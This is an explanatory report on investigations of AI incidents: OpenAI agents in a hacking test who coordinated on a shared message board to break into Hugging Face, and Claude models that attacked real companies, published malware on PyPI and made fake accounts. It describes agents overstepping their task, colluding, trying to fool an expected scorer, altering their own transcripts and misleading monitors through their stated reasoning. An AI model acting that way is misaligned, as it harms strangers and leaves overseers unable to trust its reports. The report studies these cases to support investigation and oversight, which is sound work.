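OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible for the incident, but its statement was short and left many questions unanswered. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, asking about the agent in charge, "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Schulman wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, published 13 points for OpenAI to address, including whether the two models involved had colluded. Five days after Forlini's article, OpenAI agreed to let Greenblatt and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya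 Cotra, investigate the incident themselves.

### Seven agreed questions

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigators to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was their intended use?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
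7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six questions in an earlier article on investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other questions from the article: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own inquiry.

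OpenAI had planned for one visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, so they spent six days on its premises between 30 July and 16 August. They questioned nine of its researchers and worked mainly from two sources. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Agents had split large files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, so this came to a little over 70,000 separate messages and files for the dates under investigation. The second source was a set of transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, which OpenAI enlarged during the first visit and again for the third:

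| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | about 150,000, then 1.2 million | no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 1.2 million | the main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated the cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | who wrote nearly every message, and how the attack had developed |

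### Testing the selection of transcripts

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like this tends to find agents while they are attacking, and is likely to miss agents whose earlier work would explain why the attack began.

To measure how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent behind only three of them. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and found the agent behind 25 percent of them. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, the transcripts contained roughly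 30 percent of the relevant activity.

The investigators had already proposed, on 3 August, that OpenAI supply a broader set of records, but said they were willing to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose not to supply the records, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. After repeating the test, it reversed that decision and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it used a simple, open selection rule, which was to include every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address.

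With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators could identify the author, or likely author, of 99 messages in a new random sample of 100. The true share could be as low as about 95 percent, but the set was clearly close to complete. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches or ended too early, so METR estimates that the set contains a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

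The additional transcripts changed the investigators' account as well as adding detail. They showed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of work assignments to others. The investigators had thought it referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE. The investigators, who had been unsure in early August how organised the agents were, could now trace a chain of assignments from one agent to the next.

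A report based on the first 285 transcripts could have described each one accurately and still been wrong about the incident. Second Sight faced a similar risk when it investigated Horizon using records the Post Office had chosen. The METR investigators were better placed because they could check what OpenAI had given them against the whole message board.

### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon took part.

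Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to mislead the scorer they expected. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, as agents looked for information about how the test was scored.

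To measure the agents' motives, the investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model label the reasons in their transcripts. An agent could have several:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the exercises | 89 |
| Access or credentials that many agents could use | 66 |
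| General exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model was limited to one main reason per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60 percent of agents and solutions or earlier attempts to about 30 percent. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail and the two leading categories overlap. For example, an agent might look for a record of an earlier attempt to see how the scorer had marked it.

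The order of events is better evidence for METR's conclusion than the labels, because it doesn't rely on an AI model's reading of anyone's motives. Messages on the board show that the agents could already generate flags more than two days before they broke into Hugging Face, so stealing a list of flags would have gained them very little. This doesn't settle whether the reasoning an agent wrote down actually drove its behaviour.

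Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, though this agent had itself found the credentials the attack relied on. A scan of all 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

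On concealment, the investigators found frequent reasoning about how to get past automated checks and very little about deceiving people. The finding about deception is weaker, because the scan may have missed examples.

The answer to the seventh question, OpenAI's own, was yes. Agents with impossible exercises had a reason to look for ways to cheat, and their search led them to the shared software store. OpenAI's figures support this. The hardest 22 percent of the exercises made up 93 percent of those discussed on the board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). However, a badly designed test better explains why agents wanted to cheat than why hundreds of them were willing to attack another company to do it.

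At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, but does not know what it was. The attack had therefore lost much of its force a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### OpenAI's July statements, claim by claim

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and added to it on 28 and 29 July. It called the findings preliminary. Five of its claims can be compared with the later evidence:

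| Claim in July | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The models wanted test solutions | Most of the agents sampled mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Corrected by METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model took part | The second model was never meant for release, and accounted for about 95 percent of the agents | Corrected by OpenAI, completed by METR |
| The tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" | Agents had been exchanging messages since May | Corrected by OpenAI |
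| OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | It did so three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and after earlier alerts | Completed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI had found no other activity as severe | Agents had also taken control of some of OpenAI's own systems | Not tested by outsiders |

The claim about motive came closest to being overturned. OpenAI was wrong to write that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution", because its own transcripts contained plenty of evidence of a different aim. But 89 of the 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or earlier attempts, and learning how to fool the scorer was still a way of passing the test, so it is fairer to call the claim corrected than overturned. OpenAI did not fully adopt the correction. The introduction to its August report, published on the same day as METR's, still gives the agents'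 goal as solving the exercises.

The description of the environment matched its design. But OpenAI disclosed in August that, in practice, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes in the software store in May, and that some had used the store to reach the internet by the end of that month. An internal team noticed at around the same time. The July statement described the escape onto the internet but did not mention that the agents had been communicating, which was how so many of them joined one attack.

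OpenAI's claim that it discovered the attack internally was true but left out a good deal. The alert on 19 July concerned a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and led staff to the Hugging Face attack only indirectly. Weeks earlier, on 27 June, a security tool had flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Testing resumed two days later with new restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

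OpenAI made its claim about severity on 28 July, nine days after agents had gained administrator control over a group of its internal computers. This does not contradict the claim if it was only about harm to other companies, but the claim is hard to defend if it included OpenAI's own systems.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that both companies revised their accounts, and argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting, while silent changes would be a failure. OpenAI dated its updates and left the original text in place. The most embarrassing corrections, about ignored warnings and earlier escapes, also came from OpenAI. But METR did not examine these subjects because they fell outside the agreed questions, so no outsider has confirmed that OpenAI's account of them is complete.

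### Using AI to read the records

A fast reader would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens, or around 1.5 million words, and many were longer. At 100 hours each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 working years. The investigators had six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. The agents made several kinds of error.

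The analysis agents made some plain mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

Bias in the analysis agents was harder to deal with. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied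 that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

Asking the same model again is a poor check because it may repeat its misjudgement. Hugging Face had analysed its own log with a model from a different developer, which at least had no connection with the attackers. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

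The investigators' check on their timeline is a better one because it lets readers judge how far to trust the result. The transcripts did not record when each action occurred, so the team estimated this from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 events for comparison.

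Nothing comparable exists for the table of motives. Human readers could have labelled a few dozen transcripts without seeing the AI's answers, then compared their labels with the AI's. This would have shown how often the AI misread the agents' stated reasons and whether its mistakes tended to favour the agents, though it would not have proved what drove them.

### When the record itself is unreliable

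Some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit. The Horizon accounts were weaker evidence because Fujitsu's staff could change them remotely. An AI transcript is also weaker evidence if the system under investigation can alter it, and investigators then have to treat it partly as the agent's own account of what it did.

The alterations METR found were small and easy to recognise, and its main conclusions do not depend on them. But more skilful changes would be harder to spot, and the automated scan missed at least one case the investigators already knew about, so the number they found is a minimum.

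The best protection is a second record that the agents could not reach. The message board partly served as one, because the investigators could match its contents with the transcripts. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents gained control of the systems that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they changed the copy in any important way. Hugging Face's evidence was at least outside OpenAI's control, but METR used Hugging Face's published timeline only for some technical details of the break-in.

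### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued against calling this an independent investigation. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence and computing power, and kept the right to remove any non-public information. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Some wanted outside investigators to have powers closer to those of air-accident investigators, and one suggested that the team should have publicly withdrawn once it became clear how much lay outside its remit.

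The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 and required paraphrases of the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that it marked every removal that was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot see what was removed.

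METR replies that the investigation sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, let its staff answer questions during a busy period, and raised the investigators' usage limits on its models so they could get through the data. METR also did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This is a reasonable argument for accepting imperfect terms once, since the alternative was probably to have only OpenAI's account. It is less convincing as a reason to accept such terms permanently, because every company could use it to get gentler treatment.

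The way the investigators obtained the transcripts suggests that they had some influence. In two drafts, they told OpenAI that their data was incomplete and that the published report would say so. OpenAI invited them back after each draft, and the second time it supplied nearly everything. A company that wants credit for openness has a reason to avoid a report describing what it withheld.

The critics' case is strongest on the dates, which this influence did not cover. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. In it, an agent comes across a message board that other agents are already using. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the July board came from a model it had trained while an earlier, unintended board was in operation, so training may have taught the model to look for one. The records that could settle this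 question are from May and June. The investigators had no access to them and could not test the idea on the model.

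## Explaining why a model acted as it did

METR could work out what OpenAI's agents had done from the message board and the transcripts, but most of its evidence about their motives was reasoning the agents had written. Older machines rarely raise this problem. Engineers who understood the Therac-25's race condition could explain the overdoses in Tyler, because the machine did not act on any idea of where it was. A language model's actions depend partly on what it believes its situation to be. Publishing a booby-trapped program is an ordinary move in a hacking exercise on a sealed network, but on the real internet it is an attack on strangers. An investigator has to find out which situation the model believed it was in, and whether a correct understanding would have changed what it did.

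In July 2026, Anthropic published an explanation of why Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. It withdrew a central part of that explanation in September.

### The July account

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a flag. The contractor Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

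- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its fictional target, then found a real company of the same name online. It attacked the company in four separate runs and reached a database of several hundred records.
- Claude Mythos 5 read a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published malware under that name on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the malware, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's systems.
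- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into an unrelated company. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in the model's own conduct. Anthropic said that Claude attacked real systems under a "false belief" that they were part of the exercise, which it had reached "arguably reasonably" because, according to its prompt, there was no internet. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

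Some of the evidence in the account did not fit it well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. It needed an email address to register on PyPI and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried several ways of getting money to buy a number. Anthropic conceded that a human would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

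### A rival explanation

The next day a critic who had not seen the transcripts objected online that Anthropic seemed to have learned what Claude believed from what it wrote, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives it. The critic put the chance that Claude had rationalised, settling on the belief that let it finish its task, at roughly 80 percent.

The critic also suggested experiments for Anthropic to run. It could examine the models' internal activations, or alter them so that the model represented its situation as real. It could insert a remark into the model's reasoning that this looked like the real world, and see whether the model stopped the attack. It could also place different models at the same point in the same attack, since testing three models in three different scenarios gives little evidence about which is best behaved.

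Such experiments are useful because the possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Better evidence would correct the belief and stop the attack |
| Biased reasoning | A fresh copy of the model would read the same evidence differently |
| Indifference | Better evidence would change what the model writes but not what it does |
| Pretence | The activations would represent the internet as real while the text called it simulated |

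More than one explanation can be true of the same run. A model might begin with an honest mistake and then defend it with biased reasoning.

Anthropic changed its position in two steps. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the situation was real. On 9 September, with results from several kinds of test, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had said.

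### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

Anthropic showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run (each response the model received from other software) to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1 percent of its actions. It treated 72 percent of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

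The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies whether each output looked real but did not ask the original model. Still, of the outputs that the original model classified without being asked, it labeled fewer than 2 percent as real.

The copies also hadn't read the prompt saying there was no internet, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. This could justify some of the difference, but evidence that the internet was real should add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and that each new sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the two possibilities would be about equally likely, since ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024. The signs in the transcript were not fully independent, because a good enough replica could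 produce all of them. Still, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and Anthropic found that it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

The research model did run such tests and spent about 50,000 tokens considering the results, but it concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66 percent of its evidence to be real, whereas the model itself had judged 31 percent to be real in its reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this stage many times, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

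One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads transcripts after the event to find dangerous behaviour, made a similar mistake. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When it read the actions without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. METR's analysis agents had also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Investigators can guard against this by reading the actions and tool outputs before the model's commentary.

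### Changing the evidence

The fresh copies showed that Mythos 5 had misread its evidence, but not whether reading it correctly would have stopped the attack. To find out, Anthropic altered the evidence in each model's transcript and resampled the model many times from partway through.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88 percent of runs instead of 11, but left the test environment about as often, in roughly 45 percent |
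| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Stopped within ten actions in 0 percent of runs instead of 5.5 |
| Research model | Inserted a statement in its reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped in every run |
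| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against the target in 67 percent of runs instead of 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner on the target forbidding access | Acted against it in 23 percent, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against it |

The first Mythos 5 result is what we would expect if the model were indifferent to whether its target was real, since the hints changed what it wrote but hardly affected what it did. In one continuation, it noted that the package index looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". But a wholly indifferent model would also have ignored the explicit statement that the host was live, and Mythos 5 did not. It seems to have cared whether its target was real only when the evidence was unambiguous.

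Anthropic tested the research model as the critic had suggested, and inserting a single statement always stopped the attack. This is evidence that the model's written conclusion influenced its actions. However, the model may also have taken the statement as a hint that it was supposed to stop.

The same experiments weakened the most encouraging part of the July account. When Anthropic restarted the research model at the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

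Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It had assumed that the company was a permitted target because the name matched and the test network could reach it, and it questioned this assumption in only 1.5 percent of re-runs. It already knew that the company was real, so further proof of that had little effect.

Anthropic also found that a model tends to continue whatever it has begun. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since.

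Every resampling result is harder to interpret because Anthropic restarted the models partway through their runs, with their earlier misbehaviour still in the transcript. Some of them may have continued simply because they had already begun. In the longer tests, another Claude model also simulated the responses from outside systems, which may not have matched what the real internet would have returned.

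### Questioning the model

Anthropic also paused the transcripts and asked the models about their situation, as if a supervisor had interrupted the run. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malware, it acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to around 15 percent within 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the package. By then the model had gathered more evidence that the systems were real, so an honest weighing of that evidence should have raised the figure.

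Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time in the ordinary version of a question and 27 percent when the researchers described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When challenged, it called the number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

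The contradictions show that at least some of the model's answers did not reflect a stable belief, but they don't establish which answers were honest or whether the model had a stable belief at all. Anthropic found that small changes in wording could change the answers, and that asking generally what was going on often produced a different answer from asking specifically about the internet.

Confessions deserve similar caution. The research model at least partly admitted bias in every answer, but the question had described its uneven treatment of the evidence before asking whether that was biased. Opus 4.7 always conceded that it lacked permission when the researchers asked who had granted it, but the question also asked what it should do if it could not name a specific grant. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might have made either confession.

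### Looking at the activations

The remaining possibility was that Mythos 5 had internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. Anthropic looked for this with two tools that read a model's activations. *Natural language autoencoders* turn activations into a paragraph of ordinary text. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

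Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, or 19 percent, the autoencoders produced a description of something real. The sentences that described the environment as simulated contained no hedging words such as "probably" and "perhaps", but the template lens found signs of such words at 11.6 percent of positions in them, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text.

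These results are weak evidence of some hidden doubt. The autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and the 19 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often they would describe a real system when the model was in a simulation. Their descriptions also showed signs of rationalisation in 4 percent of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

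The company calls the results inconclusive on their own and says it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Pretence therefore has the least support of the four explanations. Biased reasoning has the most, because the tests with fresh copies and follow-up questions both support it, and neither depends on reading activations.

Most of these figures also depend on AI graders that classified the models' answers, and Anthropic could not check every classification by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between two versions of the same test, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both about equally.

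### Rebuilding the test

Anthropic built simulated hacking tests that a model could solve only by breaking the rules. In 82 percent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malware or deceiving a person. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The true rates may be lower, because the AI that ran the tests was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

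In every harmful run of the replication, the model stated that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake, and this time it was right. The replication could therefore reproduce the models' actions but not their original error, which was mistaking the real world for a simulation. Adding detail to the simulation cannot remove this difference, because the test would need real people, and researchers cannot safely let a model attack strangers to see what it believes about them.

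A second incident provided evidence from outside the company. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. The test's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model acted against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It continued even after someone told it that its targets were real. A plain statement of this kind had stopped the attack in Anthropic's resampling, but evidently does not work in every situation.

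AISI (2026) and Anthropic investigated this incident separately and published their findings on the same day in October. AISI was examining its own failed test, so it also had an interest in the outcome, but it did not answer to Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's simulated replications, Mythos 5 again gave invalid reasons for concluding that people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, and it supports Anthropic's September account over the one from July. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

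According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in these replications. The models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being evaluated, as Volkswagen's cars did to pass emissions tests.

### Where the bias came from

Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training for why it reasoned this way and found no single cause. In about 0.025 percent of training episodes, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website was only a simulation. Much of Claude's training takes place in simulations, so the model may have learned to assume it was in one whenever it was unsure.

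Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a version with more tasks of this type and scored its reasoning for bias on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. That version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

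This experiment is better evidence about the cause than anything in the transcripts, because it changes the training and measures the effect. It also shows how much of the explanation an outsider could never have found alone, since nobody outside Anthropic knew that the second version existed.

### The contractor's explanation

Whether Claude's mistakes were reasonable also depends on how Irregular set up the tests, and the accounts of that conflict. In July Anthropic blamed both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. A misconfiguration means somebody chose the wrong setting, while a misunderstanding suggests the companies had different ideas of what the setting should be. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also argues that controlled access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations".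 It does not say who left the connection open.

Irregular also says the disclosures all stem from "a single evaluation scenario" and are not materially separate incidents. That account fits the case in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

Irregular blames "human oversight" for the shared name, adds that the real site was not widely known, and recommends repeated checks because new sites keep appearing. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different causes and only one can be the actual cause. The first two are compatible, since a careless check is most likely to miss an obscure site. But if the site appeared only after Irregular designed the test, nobody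 could have overlooked it at the start.

The two accounts also differ on what Opus 4.7 was told. Irregular says the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both statements could be true, but a model that had the right addresses had less excuse for attacking a public website. Outsiders could not settle this in September because Anthropic released only the Mythos 5 transcript.

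Irregular maintains that the shared-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Anthropic's resampling contradicts this. From the same point in the Opus 4.7 transcript, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 82 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in about 17 percent. Woodward criticised Irregular's post because "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The news site Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

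### Who overturned the July account?

In a July post, the critic showed by argument that Anthropic's evidence could not support a confident claim about belief, but did not reconstruct what happened or prove the claim false. Anthropic then did the reconstruction itself, using several of the methods the critic had named, though its September assessment reports no attempt to alter the activations. Anthropic does not credit the post in either of its later accounts, and it may have planned similar tests anyway, since it was already discussing an outside review with METR on 30 July.

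The critic was also right about comparing models. In July Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. It later placed nine models at the point where the research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours. The older Opus 4.6 held back in about 85 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and the research model almost never did.

The July account was right about the open connection, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred without it. The claim that Claude believed it was in a simulation has lost much of its support, but nobody has disproved it.

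Outsiders had more success checking what had happened than why. In *The recent Anthropic security incident*, Hakan (2026) reports that someone known as Boyd, a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents, identified the malicious package as "mlflow-ui" before Anthropic published the transcript. Hakan, a journalist, checked this against public records, which showed that the standard installation program downloaded the package 19 times on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Both figures are broadly consistent with Anthropic's account of 15 affected systems and less than an hour online, since one system can download a package more than once. Anthropic first wrote in September that the package was online for about 90 minutes, and corrected this the next day.

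The 1,022-page transcript, which Anthropic had promised within a week of its July statement, came out in September. Anyone can compare the model's reasoning with the evidence it had, but they cannot repeat the resampling or read the activations without access to the model. METR has agreed to investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff. By late November 2026 it had published no findings on the incidents, though it had published other work on the company, including *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

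The planned review had already corrected the record. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and broke into a stranger's computer. The July statement had counted three incidents, the earliest in April, so both the count and the date were wrong. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

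## What access each question about an AI incident requires

Outsiders could identify the malicious package in the Mythos 5 incident but could not explain why the model had published it. The access an investigator needs depends on the question:

| Question | Evidence | Minimum access | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | A repeat of the failure, or a record of it that the maker did not write | Public interface, or the victim's own logs | Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |
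| How often would it happen? | Many runs under the original conditions | Fixed snapshot, system prompt and tool configuration | A handful of attempts could not show how often Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views |
| What was the sequence? | A dated record of every action | Full transcript, checked against a second record | METR matched OpenAI's transcripts with the agents' message board |
| What did the model have before it? | Its instructions, files and tool outputs | Full transcript, system prompt and tool configuration | Anthropic and Irregular gave different accounts of Opus 4.7's instructions |
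| Why did it act so? | Reruns with one piece of evidence changed | Full transcript and a fixed snapshot; activations and weights to look for unstated beliefs | Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5 undermined its own July explanation |
| Did training produce the behaviour? | Versions of the model trained with and without the suspected cause | Training data, the means to retrain, and interviews with staff | Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more impossible tasks, and its reasoning was less biased |
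| Would the proposed fix work? | Runs with and without the fix | Fixed snapshot and the repaired version | California's regulator tested Volkswagen's recalled cars and found only a limited improvement |

Staff interviews rarely settle a question alone, but investigators can learn from them which records exist and what to ask for next. More technical access does not always help. Someone with a model's weights but no transcript could study the model at length without learning which files it had deleted.

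Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank this evidence by how long it lasts. A model's activations may vanish within a single request, and so may the full text it was working from, unless somebody logged it. Logs and document stores last longer but can change. Weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of a cause, but usually the developer keeps them and the victim can't get access.

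### How the frameworks define access

When Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), outside auditors of the leading models usually had only black-box access. They argued that this was not enough because an auditor with such access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, cannot test the model separately from the filters around it, and cannot rely on the model's explanations of its own answers.

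Casper and colleagues gave the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Test conversations can reveal pandering but cannot rule it out. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the chatbot's activations would be much stronger evidence that it did not pander. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

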